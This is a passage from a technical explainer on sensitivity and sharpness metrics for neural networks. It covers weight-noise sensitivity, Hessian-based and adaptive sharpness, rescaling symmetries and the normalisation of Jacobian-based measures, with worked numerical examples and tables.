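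Shapley effects, which come from game theory, restore shares that add up to one. An input's share is the increase in explained variance when that input is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the inputs. In the product example, each input gets half. In Iooss and Prieur's example with ρ = 0.9, x₂ gets a share of 0.405 because knowing it helps predict the output, even though the function does not use x₂ and its derivative with respect to x₂ is therefore 0.

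Even Shapley effects can rank the wrong variable first when the aim is to reduce the output's variance. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque added up three normal inputs with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The correlation was 0.75 between the first input and each of the others, and 0.15 between the second and third. The first input had the largest Shapley effect, 0.46, and a first-order index of 0.95. Yet reducing its standard deviation by 20 per cent lowered the output variance only from 2.06 to 1.95, while the same reduction for the third input lowered it to 1.60. Every derivative of the sum is 1, so multiplying each by its input's standard deviation gives 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which correctly ranks the third input first.

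## Perturbing the weights

Small errors in a network's weights change its output and therefore its loss. Chip designers are mainly interested in the change in output. Researchers measure the change in loss mainly because they suspect that networks generalise better when the loss is flat around the trained weights. Both changes depend on the scale of the layers, which can differ greatly between two networks that compute the same function.

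### Additive and multiplicative noise

Suppose every weight wⱼ receives independent noise with mean zero and variance s². The derivation for input noise carries over with weights in place of inputs. To first order, the expected squared output change at one input is

E‖Δf‖² ≈ s² Σₖⱼ (∂fₖ/∂wⱼ)²,

where k runs over the outputs and j over the weights. This noise is additive, because its size doesn't depend on the weight. Multiplicative noise changes wⱼ to wⱼ(1 + εⱼ), where εⱼ has variance s², so each term gains a factor wⱼ²:

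E‖Δf‖² ≈ s² Σₖⱼ wⱼ² (∂fₖ/∂wⱼ)².

In the running example, noise in W₂ changes the logits by ΔW₂h, where h = (2, 1) is the output of the hidden layer. Each logit's change has variance (2² + 1²)s² = 5s², so the variances of the two logits sum to 10s². Noise in W₁ changes the logits by W₂ΔW₁x, which adds 2s² to the variance of each logit and brings the sum to 14s².

Multiplicative noise doesn't affect the four weights that are zero. The first logit is the product of the weights 2 and 1 and an input of 1, so errors in the two weights change it by 2(ε₁ + ε₂), which has variance 8s². The change in the second logit has variance 2s², for a total of 10s².

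Multiplying W₁ by 10 and dividing W₂ by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. But h becomes (20, 10), so additive noise in W₂ now contributes 1,000s² and additive noise in W₁ contributes 0.04s², which raises the total from 14s² to about 1,000s². Under multiplicative noise, the total stays at 10s², because when a weight is multiplied by some factor, its derivative is divided by the same factor.

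The difference between the two networks matters in hardware. Additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the original network's prediction in about 0.4 per cent of cases and the rescaled network's in about 38 per cent. A designer can also rescale in the other direction, dividing the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by √2 and multiplying its outgoing weights by √2. This lowers the total from 14s² to 12s², the lowest that rescaling can achieve here. Redundancy can reduce the multiplicative total too. Replacing each hidden neuron with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight lowers it from 10s² to 5s², because independent errors partly cancel.

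The number format determines which kind of noise is the better model. Floating-point storage keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so its rounding errors are roughly multiplicative. Fixed-point storage rounds to a fixed step, so its errors resemble additive noise. But if the step is proportional to the largest weight in each layer, rescaling a layer also rescales its errors, and the total in the example stays at 14s². Engineers use these kinds of scores to decide which layers can tolerate low precision.

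Both formulas use the squared derivatives for each input separately. Most software sums the gradients over a batch, and squaring that sum gives a different result because derivatives with opposite signs cancel. With many outputs, random signs reduce the computation, as they do for the input Jacobian. Choi and Choi derived their formulas for single-output perceptrons and suggested a few measures for several outputs.

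### Average and worst-case sharpness

Let L be the loss on a set of training examples, w the list of all weights and ρ the size of the perturbation. There are two common versions of sharpness:

S_avg = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in every weight, and

S_max = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ of length at most ρ.

For small perturbations, both follow from the second-order expansion

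L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. The term with the gradient averages to zero over random noise, so S_avg ≈ (ρ²/2) tr H, where tr H is the Hessian trace. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the worst perturbation follows the direction of greatest curvature and S_max ≈ (ρ²/2) λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H.

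Away from a minimum, the gradient dominates and S_max ≈ ρ‖g‖. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that worst-case sharpness at a small radius measures different properties of the loss depending on whether training has come close to a minimum. In the running example, if the first class is correct at (1, 1), the cross-entropy loss is 0.313 and would keep falling as the margin grew, so there is no minimum. The gradient has length 1.01, so S_max is about 1.01ρ for small ρ, whatever the Hessian is.

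The trace of the Hessian H is easy to find here because each logit is a linear function of any single weight, as long as no ReLU switches on or off, so all the curvature on the diagonal comes from the softmax. Each diagonal entry is p₁p₂ = 0.197 times the squared derivative of the logit difference with respect to the corresponding weight. These squared derivatives add up to 14, so the trace is 2.75.

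The Hessian describes curvature only at the trained weights. The function w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, yet it rises to 1 at w = 1 and to 16 at w = 2. In a ReLU network, a larger perturbation can also switch neurons on or off, and the Hessian contains no information about the network's behaviour beyond that point.

Measuring worst-case sharpness at a larger radius requires searching for the worst perturbation. Andriushchenko and colleagues applied an adversarial attack algorithm to the weights instead of the inputs and found that 20 gradient steps were typically enough. The search can miss the worst perturbation, so its result is a lower bound. They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training points without data augmentation, because changing the architecture or the data changes the loss surface.

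### One function with almost any sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks to argue against most definitions of sharpness. Multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α leaves the function and its test error unchanged. However, the second derivatives in the first-layer weights shrink by a factor of α², and those in the second-layer weights grow by the same factor. At any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, one can therefore choose α to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

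The two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x makes this easy to check. With a single training example at x = 1 and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum and gives the same function. At each minimum, the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 in the direction along the curve and 2(w₁² + w₂²) in the perpendicular direction. The second eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1), 18.2 at (3, 1/3) and 200 at (10, 0.1).

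Measuring flatness by volume doesn't help. By this measure, a minimum is flat if a large connected region around it has nearly the same loss. In the two-weight network, this region is a strip along the curve, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither weight matrix is zero, so all such minima are equally flat.

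Rescaling can raise the Hessian trace without limit, but it usually can't lower it below some positive minimum. If T₁ and T₂ are the two layers' contributions, the trace after rescaling by α is T₁/α² + α²T₂, which is at least 2√(T₁T₂). In the running example, the minimum from rescaling whole layers is 2.49, and the tenfold rescaling gives a trace of 197.

This objection shows that raw sharpness depends on both a property of the function and an arbitrary choice of scale, so a useful measure has to remove the scale or fix it by a rule. Flatness could still be relevant to generalisation.

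### Adaptive sharpness

One repair is to make the permitted change in each weight proportional to the weight itself. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in the loss over all perturbations δ with

‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ, where T = diag(|w₁|, |w₂|, …).

Suppose a diagonal matrix A rescales the weights w without changing the function. Perturbing Aw by Aδ then gives the same loss as perturbing w by δ. Dividing Aδ by Aw, entry by entry, also gives the same numbers as dividing δ by w. The searches around w and Aw therefore cover the same functions and find the same maximum, which proves invariance.

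The average-case version uses multiplicative noise, and for small ρ it equals ρ²/2 times Σⱼ wⱼ²Hⱼⱼ. In the running example this sum is 1.97 both before and after the rescaling. Estimating the sum takes about as much computation as estimating the ordinary trace, because the only change to the Girard–Hutchinson estimator is that the entries of its random vectors are multiplied by the weights.

Kwon and colleagues also propose a filter-wise version, in which all the weights of a convolution filter share the filter's norm as their scale. This version cancels the rescaling of whole layers but not of individual channels, although they present it as invariant to channel rescaling. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 for each of two input channels, and a rescaling divides the first weight by 10. The filter's norm falls only from 1.41 to 1.00, so the permitted error in the first weight falls by 29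 per cent instead of the 90 per cent needed for invariance.

Biases, the constants added in each layer, need separate treatment. Adding 100 to every output bias leaves the probabilities unchanged but would allow those biases to change much more. Kwon and colleagues therefore replace the bias entries in T with constants. But a constant doesn't cancel the rescaling of a hidden neuron's bias. In a plain ReLU classifier, using constants only for the output biases would keep both invariances. They also add a small number to every entry of T for numerical stability, which makes the invariance slightly inexact.

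Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the logits. In the running example, multiplying W₂ by 10 doesn't change the predicted class but lowers the sum from 1.97 to 0.045, because the softmax nearly saturates. To fix this, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopt a proposal by Tsuzuku and colleagues to divide the logits at each input by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss. This can't work with two classes, because the normalised logits then always differ by 2 and the loss changes only when the prediction flips.

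### Minimum sharpness

Another way to remove the scale is to search all rescaled versions of the network for the least sharp one. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, define their metric as the smallest Hessian trace that rescaling whole layers can produce. No search is necessary, because the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives the answer directly. For a network with D layers and no biases, it is

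D (T₁ × T₂ × … × T_D)^(1/D),

where T_d is the part of the Hessian trace that belongs to layer d. With two layers this is the lower limit 2√(T₁T₂) from above.

The traces can be calculated without building the Hessian. For K classes, this takes K + 1 forward and backward passes over the data, one for each logit and one for the logarithm of the softmax denominator. For 1,000 examples on a fully connected network, it took 0.021 seconds, compared with 12.23 seconds for a direct calculation. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 1,001 passes, and a random estimate of each layer's trace would probably be quicker. The printed formula for the trace omits the squares on the gradient norms. An implementation needs to include them, because the rescaling rule in the same paper requires them.

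Minimum sharpness is invariant to the rescaling of whole layers but not of individual neurons. Multiplying only the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged but raises minimum sharpness from 2.49 to 15.8. Minimising over each neuron's scale separately would give 2.36 both before and after this rescaling.

### Fisher-information sharpness

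Dinh and colleagues point out that changes of coordinates other than rescaling can also alter the curvature. A metric invariant to all smooth changes of coordinates has to measure perturbations by their effect on the network's predictions. The Fisher information matrix G does this. Its entries are averages of products of derivatives of log-probabilities, and δᵀGδ is approximately proportional to how far a small weight change δ moves the predicted distribution.

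*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as tr(G⁻¹H). At a minimum of the loss, a change of coordinates with Jacobian M turns G into M⁻ᵀGM⁻¹ and H into M⁻ᵀHM⁻¹. The factors of M cancel inside the trace, so the sharpness stays the same.

The proof assumes that G has an inverse, but in a ReLU network it never does. Moving the weights along a rescaling symmetry changes no prediction, so G is zero in that direction. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) proves the corresponding fact for a closely related matrix, and *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* notes the same degeneracy in transformers.

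For networks of practical size, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonals and add a damping constant λ to avoid dividing by zero:

Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ / (Gⱼⱼ + λ).

They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant and suggest estimators that keep more of the matrix's structure. But the diagonal version has a more serious problem for ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss. Each logit is linear in any single weight, so Hⱼⱼ and Gⱼⱼ are equal if both cover the same inputs. Without damping or estimation error, the sum is then just the number of weights that affect the output, which is 8 for the running example and for almost any other network of the same size with both neurons active.

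In their measurements, the metric also seems to add little to the ordinary Hessian trace. Across the MNIST runs with different batch sizes, the average Fisher sharpness ranged from 388 to 71,656, but it was always about 500 times the Hessian trace, so both ranked these networks in the same order. One would expect a constant ratio if λ were much larger than the entries of G. As printed, their bound on the generalisation gap also has the sharpness in the denominator, so it is lower for sharper networks.

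### Sharpness after removing the symmetries

Several recent papers treat all the weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point in a space called the quotient. In the two-weight network, each curve w₁w₂ = u becomes one point with coordinate u, and the loss becomes (u − 1)², whose second derivative at the minimum is 2. Moving along the curve no longer has any effect because the quotient has no such direction.

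*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on this space. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper minimum. If the network fits every training target exactly and the loss is the square loss, quotient flatness equals the mean squared length of the output's gradient on the quotient.

The quotient removes the choice among equivalent weight settings, but measuring sharpness on it still requires a definition of length. Suppose the training target in the two-weight network is c instead of 1. If length means the change in u, the curvature at the minimum is 2 for every c. If it means the relative change in u, the curvature is 2c², so a network that fits a target of 10 is 100 times as sharp as one that fits a target of 1. Miyagawa assumes a fixed measure of length but leaves the choice open.

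Dong and Cheng explicitly choose to measure the length of a weight change by its squared effect on the outputs for the training inputs, which is zero along the symmetries and positive in every other direction. This measure is suited to studying how a network's function changes during training, but it has the same weakness as the Fisher matrix when used to scale sharpness. For the square loss at a perfect fit, the Hessian equals the matrix that defines this length, so the curvature is 1 in every direction.

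Their construction covers networks with one hidden layer. It excludes points where a neuron has zero weights or two neurons compute the same feature, and the quotient is not a smooth space at those points. Large trained networks may well contain such neurons.

The table gives the small-perturbation versions of four metrics for the running example, without the factor ρ²/2. The first three networks compute the same function. The fourth multiplies their logits by ten and makes the same predictions.

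| Metric | Original | W₁ × 10, W₂ ÷ 10 | Only the first hidden neuron rescaled | W₂ × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2.75 | 197 | 158 | 0.019 |
| Adaptive sharpness, element-wise | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.045 |
| Minimum sharpness | 2.49 | 2.49 | 15.8 | 0.006 |
| Diagonal Fisher sharpness, no damping | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

### Further symmetries in transformers

Transformers and other modern networks have symmetries beyond those of plain ReLU networks. A normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before it by any positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, even without a compensating change elsewhere. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that element-wise adaptive sharpness is invariant to this rescaling and the other multiplicative symmetries of residual networks and vision transformers. Minimum sharpness is not invariant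 to this rescaling, because only one factor in its product changes.

The rescaling symmetry on their list is only approximate in the many transformers that use the GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU. Scaling the GELU's input doesn't scale its output by exactly the same factor: its output is 0.84 for an input of 1 and 10.0 for an input of 10. If a neuron's input is 1, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing ones by 10 would therefore raise its contribution by 19 per cent.

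Attention has a much larger symmetry. The score between two tokens x and y is xᵀW_QW_Kᵀy, where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_QA and W_K with W_KA⁻ᵀ leaves the product W_QW_Kᵀ unchanged. Adaptive sharpness handles only the cases where A rescales individual coordinates. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) suspect in *Hide & Seek* that this is why earlier studies found so little relation between sharpness and generalisation in transformers.

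Even with adaptive scaling, measured sensitivity can depend heavily on how the same product is factored. For example, let W_Q and W_K both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Under multiplicative noise of variance s², the expected squared change in W_QW_Kᵀ is 4s² to leading order in s. Now replace W_Q with W_QA and W_K with W_KA⁻ᵀ, where A has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). The product is still the identity, but the expected squared change rises to 404s².

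If tokens have d entries and the query and key matrices have h columns each, the symmetry makes h² of the matrices' 2dh weights redundant. That is half of them if h = d, but only about 4 per cent for a head with h = 64 and d = 768. Fewer weights are redundant in transformers that use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their position in the text and so breaks part of the symmetry. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) describes which part remains.

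da Silva and colleagues propose geodesic sharpness, which searches for the worst perturbation on the quotient. It differs from adaptive sharpness in two ways. It measures the size of a perturbation in a way that respects the whole symmetry, and it moves the weights along geodesics, the quotient's equivalent of straight lines, which are generally curved in the original weight space. If one ignores this curvature, the method reduces to existing adaptive measures.

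The problem has an exact solution for simple diagonal networks, but the geodesics for attention layers had to be approximated. The search needs only gradients, which take much less computation than Hessians, and it has been run on large vision and language transformers. Anyone who applies it to a new architecture first has to work out that architecture's symmetries.

### How weight and input sensitivity are linked

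A change in the first layer's weights can have the same effect as a change in the input. If the input x changes by δ, the first layer's output before the activation changes by W₁δ. Adding W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁ while keeping x fixed produces the same change. The later layers receive the same values in both cases, so if an input change strongly affects the network's output, the corresponding weight change does too.

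This gives a bound. Let J be the input Jacobian and let J₁ contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the first layer's weights. Then

‖J‖_F² ≤ (‖W₁‖₂² / ‖x‖²) ‖J₁‖_F².

In the running example, the left side is 5 and the right side is (4/2) × 4 = 8. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, prove a version that averages over the training data and uses the derivatives with respect to all the weights. Using all the weights raises the right side to 28 at the example's single input. The tenfold rescaling raises it further, to about 200,000, although the function and its Jacobian are unchanged. The bound that uses only the first layer's weights stays at 8.

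Gamba and colleagues go on to relate the curvature of the loss to input sensitivity. For the square loss near a minimum, they prove that the mean squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most about

(‖W₁‖₂² / x_min²) × 2L_max × tr H,

where x_min is the length of the shortest training input and L_max is the largest loss on any training example. Low curvature therefore limits how much the loss reacts to the input. If the network fits every training target exactly, however, L_max is zero and so is the gradient of the loss, so the bound gives no information about how much the output reacts.

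They also measured both quantities in convolutional and residual networks of increasing width, trained on CIFAR images with up to 20 per cent of the labels randomly changed. The Hessian trace and the input gradient of the loss both rose until the networks were just wide enough to classify every training image correctly, then fell. The root mean square of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the training images followed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the two kinds of sensitivity rise and fall together as width changes, but it doesn't show that curvature controls input sensitivity, because width may affect both separately.

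When the fit is exact, Miyagawa's theorem bounds the mean squared gradient of the output with respect to the input by quotient flatness times Λ²C²/x_min². Here Λ is the spectral norm of the first layer for a chosen representative of each set of equivalent weights, and the constant C limits how large the first-layer gradient can be relative to the gradient on the quotient. The theorem assumes that C exists, so computing the bound for a particular network requires finding its value.

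All these bounds show that low sharpness limits input sensitivity if the first layer's norm is moderate and no training input is close to zero. When sharpness is high, input sensitivity can be high or low, because rescaling the weights can raise the Hessian trace without limit while leaving the input Jacobian unchanged.

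## Making values comparable across networks and datasets

If an image classifier's pixel values are rescaled from 0–1 to 0–255 and its first-layer weights are divided by 255, its outputs stay the same but its Jacobian norm becomes 255 times smaller. In the running example, the Frobenius norm would fall from 2.236 to 0.0088.

Both norms are correct. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, so the RMS output change is 0.224 on both. Comparing the norms is misleading only if the scale of the noise is ignored. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the problem gets worse when a metric covers inputs and weights together, because how much each contributes to the metric then depends on its units.

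Normalising a metric means deciding which changes should not affect its value. The main candidates are changes in the input's units, the number of inputs and the output's scale, and the addition of a constant to the output.

### Dividing by the square root of the dimension

If the network has d inputs, dividing the Frobenius norm by √d gives the RMS effect of a random perturbation of length 1. This corrects for noise of a given standard deviation forming a longer vector when there are more inputs, but it does not make the value independent of image resolution.

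If we duplicate both inputs of the running example and halve each first-layer weight, the logits stay the same, but the Frobenius norm falls from 2.236 to 1.581. Dividing by √d widens this gap, giving 1.581 before duplication and 0.791 after. Multiplying by √d would cancel the effect of duplication, giving 3.162 in both cases.

Whether to multiply the Frobenius norm by √d depends on the noise. If each copy of an input receives independent noise, the errors partly average out, so the network with duplicated inputs is less sensitive by a factor of √2, and the plain Frobenius norm is right. If a change in lighting affects both copies equally, the output moves as much as it did before the inputs were duplicated, and the product with √d is the better summary.

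### Dividing by the length of the input and output

Numerical analysts describe the sensitivity of a calculation by its relative condition number, which is the largest relative change in the output per relative change in the input. For a small perturbation δ, the output changes by at most ‖J‖₂‖δ‖. Dividing this by ‖f(x)‖, and dividing ‖δ‖ by ‖x‖, gives

κ(x) = ‖J‖₂ ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

In the running example this is 2 × √2/√5 = 1.265, so changing the input by 1 per cent of its length changes the logits by at most 1.265 per cent of their length. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) derives a similar quantity and favours relative changes because, if a network shrinks its inputs, a small output change may still be large compared with the output. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) treats the condition number as the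 relative equivalent of the Lipschitz constant and notes that one can restate Lipschitz guarantees in terms of it.

κ stays at 1.265 if the input's units change, if every input is duplicated or if the logits are ten times as large. But it changes when a constant is added to the inputs or logits. Adding 100 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged and lowers κ to 0.020. Adding 100 to both inputs and adjusting the first-layer biases to cancel the shift raises κ to 128. Many people subtract the average image from their data. An image equal to the average then has length zero, so κ is zero however sharply the network's output changes there.

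Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, tested the condition number on a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST. For 1,000 correctly classified images, they compared κ with the smallest perturbation their attack found, measured relative to the image's length. The correlation was −0.52, so images with a high κ tended to need smaller perturbations, but the relationship was loose. One likely reason is that κ depends on the length of the logit vector, while a change of class depends on the margin.

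They also tried a version in which each pixel can change only by a percentage of its own value. A black background then stays black, and the perturbation resembles uneven ink. The corresponding condition number is

maxᵢ Σⱼ |Jᵢⱼ xⱼ| / maxᵢ |fᵢ(x)|,

which is 1 in the running example. Each derivative appears multiplied by its own input, so the value doesn't change even if every input has different units, as in a table of ages and incomes. Its correlation with the attack sizes was weaker, at −0.33 and −0.34 for two attacks. Beerens and Higham suggest that these attacks needed larger perturbations, for which the linear approximation is less accurate.

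Average-case metrics have a relative version too. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, multiply standard normal noise by the length of the input, and divide the mean squared output change by the squared length of the output. For a matrix M this relative noise sensitivity is exactly

‖M‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖².

For the matrix diag(2, 1), the noise sensitivity is 2 at the input (1, 1), 1.25 at (1, 0) and 5 at (0, 1). It is lowest when the input lies in the direction that the matrix stretches most, because the matrix then amplifies the input more than the noise, which is spread over all directions.

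The formula is exact only for linear maps. The prescribed noise is typically √d times as long as the input, which is enough to switch many ReLUs off. In the running example, the formula gives 2 but the full definition gives 1.32. For a network, it is safer to use the Jacobian in place of M, or to reduce the noise and divide the result by the noise variance.

Relative noise also makes layers of one network comparable when their activations differ in size. Arora and colleagues added noise with a norm equal to 10 per cent of the norm of a layer's input at various layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The relative error shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers.

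### Measuring the change in the predicted distribution

For a classifier, one can avoid choosing a scale for the logits by measuring how far the predicted probabilities move. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero if they are identical. For a small input change δ, it is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input:

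F = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J.

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits and p is the vector of probabilities. In the running example, F is 0.197 times the matrix with rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). F has rank one, so its trace and largest eigenvalue are both 0.983. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore causes an average divergence of about 0.01 × 0.983/2 = 0.0049.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change F, even if that amount varies from input to input. But F depends on the input's units, and converting the pixels to the range 0 to 255 divides F by 65,025. F also depends on the network's confidence, so multiplying the logits by ten lowers the trace to 0.023, although the distance to a changed prediction stays at 0.447.

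Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose the largest eigenvalue of F as a robustness metric. They bound it by

2 maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) ‖J‖₂².

The factor of 2 appears in the paper's appendix but not in the main text. It is necessary because, in the running example, the bound without it is 0.786, which is below the true eigenvalue of 0.983. With the factor, the bound is 1.573.

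For four networks trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples, the eigenvalue and its reciprocal were each averaged over images. A high mean eigenvalue indicates sensitivity, and a high mean reciprocal indicates robustness.

| Network | Mean largest eigenvalue | Mean reciprocal |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 |

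The two averages give conflicting results for ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. For VGG16, the mean reciprocal is almost 9,000 times the reciprocal of the mean. Images on which the network is nearly certain have eigenvalues close to zero and probably dominate the mean reciprocal, so a median would be a safer summary.

*Beyond Activation Alignment* extends the idea to outputs that aren't probabilities by using F = JᵀΣ⁻¹J, where Σ is the covariance of the output noise. Changing the outputs' units rescales J and Σ in ways that cancel, so F stays the same.

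### An invariance that removes too much

Shu and Zhu wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the units of the perturbed quantities at all. They take an objective ℓ, such as the cross-entropy loss, and compare its change with the distance that the predicted distribution moves:

FI = max over h of (∇ℓ · h)² / (hᵀGh),

where h is a direction of perturbation and G is the Fisher matrix for whatever is being perturbed. Rescaling the inputs or weights changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Shu and Zhu prove that FI is invariant under every smooth, invertible change of coordinates with a smooth inverse.

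For perturbations of a whole image, however, this invariance usually removes the Jacobian as well. Suppose the loss is −log p_y, where y is the label, and let uₖ be the change in logit k. The loss then changes by ū − u_y, where ū is the average of the uₖ weighted by the probabilities. The denominator is the variance of the uₖ under the same weights. If the perturbation can move the logits in every direction that affects the probabilities, the ratio is largest when only logit y changes, which gives

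FI = (1 − p_y)² / (p_y(1 − p_y)) = (1 − p_y)/p_y.

In the running example, this value is 0.27/0.73 = 0.37 for the first class. It depends only on the label's probability, so a steep network and a flat one with the same probabilities get the same value. An image usually has far more pixels than there are classes, so the condition is easy to meet.

This fits Shu and Zhu's results. The training images with the highest FI were mostly ones people also find hard to recognise. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the 75th percentile of FI for the predicted class was 0.0029 on training images and 0.031 on test images. By the formula, these values correspond to predicted probabilities of 0.997 and 0.97. The values in Shu and Zhu's single-pixel maps still contain information about the Jacobian, because one pixel can't move ten logits independently.

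### Dividing by the spread of the data

Offsets cause no trouble if the reference is the spread of the data instead of the length of one input. Let Cov_x and Cov_f be the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs over the data. The trace of each is the total variance. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, treats this variance as signal and asks how a network changes the ratio of signal to noise. For small independent noise of equal strength in every input, his normalised sensitivity χ satisfies

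χ² = E‖J‖_F² × (tr Cov_x / d) / tr Cov_f,

where E is the average over the data. A network with χ = 2 doubles the noise relative to the signal, and one with χ = 0.5 halves it.

Even linear functions can have different values of χ. Suppose two inputs have variances of 9 and 1. A network that outputs only the first input has χ = √(5/9) ≈ 0.75, while one that outputs only the second has χ = √5 ≈ 2.24, because the first input carries more signal for the same noise.

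### Deriving the nonlinearity coefficient

Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, set out to measure how far a network is from linear. The prediction f(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at x, is exact for every input change δ if the function is linear, but accurate only for small δ if it is not. They want to know how small δ has to be compared with the differences in the data.

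They draw δ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Cov_x, so that it is typically as large as an input's deviation from the average. At a given x, the mean squared change that the Jacobian predicts is

E‖Jδ‖² = E tr(Jδδᵀ Jᵀ) = tr(J Cov_x Jᵀ).

The true output, however, stays within the range of values that the network produces on the data, and the squared size of that range is roughly tr Cov_f. If the predicted change is ten times the size of the range, the linear prediction must fail after about a tenth of the step δ. The nonlinearity coefficient is this ratio, with the numerator averaged over the data:

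NLC = √( E tr(J Cov_x Jᵀ) / tr Cov_f ).

For a linear function f(x) = Ax + b, the Jacobian is A everywhere and Cov_f = A Cov_x Aᵀ, so the NLC is 1. Both networks in the example with variances of 9 and 1 therefore have an NLC of 1. The NLC equals Labatie's χ when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

For a single ReLU with a standard normal input, the slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is 0.5. The mean squared output is also 0.5 and the mean output is 1/√(2π), which gives

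NLC = √( 0.5 / (0.5 − 1/(2π)) ) = 1.211.

The running example has the same NLC for standard normal inputs because it consists of two separate ReLUs, and the factor for each appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

When the inputs are normally distributed, the squared NLC is the function's average polynomial degree, weighted by variance. Hermite polynomials split the function into uncorrelated parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. A part of degree k adds its variance to the denominator of the squared NLC and k times its variance to the numerator. The product x₁x₂ has degree 2 and an NLC of √2, and the ReLU has an average degree of 1.47. The decomposition also explains two theorems that Philipp (2021) proves in a longer work, also called *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*. For normal inputs the NLC is at least 1, and it is at least √2 if the best linear fit to the function is flat.

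Computing the NLC doesn't require a covariance matrix, because only the mean and covariance of δ matter. For each input x, δ can be a randomly chosen data point x′ minus the average input. A single forward derivative pass then gives Jδ. The average of ‖Jδ‖² over many such pairs, divided by the total variance of the outputs, estimates the squared NLC.

### Growth with depth

Batch normalisation gives each neuron's input a mean of zero and a variance of one over a batch of examples. In a wide, untrained network with batch normalisation, these inputs are approximately standard normal, so each ReLU layer should multiply the NLC by about 1.211. The table compares this prediction with the values Philipp and Carbonell measured on CIFAR-10. A network of depth n has n − 1 ReLU layers.

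| Depth | Measured NLC | 1.211 to the power of the number of ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 5.97 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 15.2 | 14.6 |
| 25 | 95.8 | 99 |
| 50 | 9,952 | 11,900 |

The NLC grows more slowly with depth when the activation function is smoother. For tanh, the factor per layer is 1.085, which predicts an NLC of 50 for a network of depth 49, and the measured value was 60. The rule failed for two of the eight activation functions tested, both based on squaring, because a few inputs grew in length from layer to layer while most shrank towards zero. Labatie found that sensitivity grows with depth as a power law instead of exponentially in batch-normalised networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer.

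### Seven metrics under changes that should not matter

The table shows five changes to the running example, none of which affects the predicted class. The first five rows give values at (1, 1), and the last two assume standard normal inputs before the change. Relative noise sensitivity uses the Jacobian formula.

| Metric | Original | Inputs × 255 | Inputs duplicated | Logits × 10 | 100 added to each logit | 100 added to each input |
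|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 2.236 | 0.0088 | 1.581 | 22.36 | 2.236 | 2.236 |
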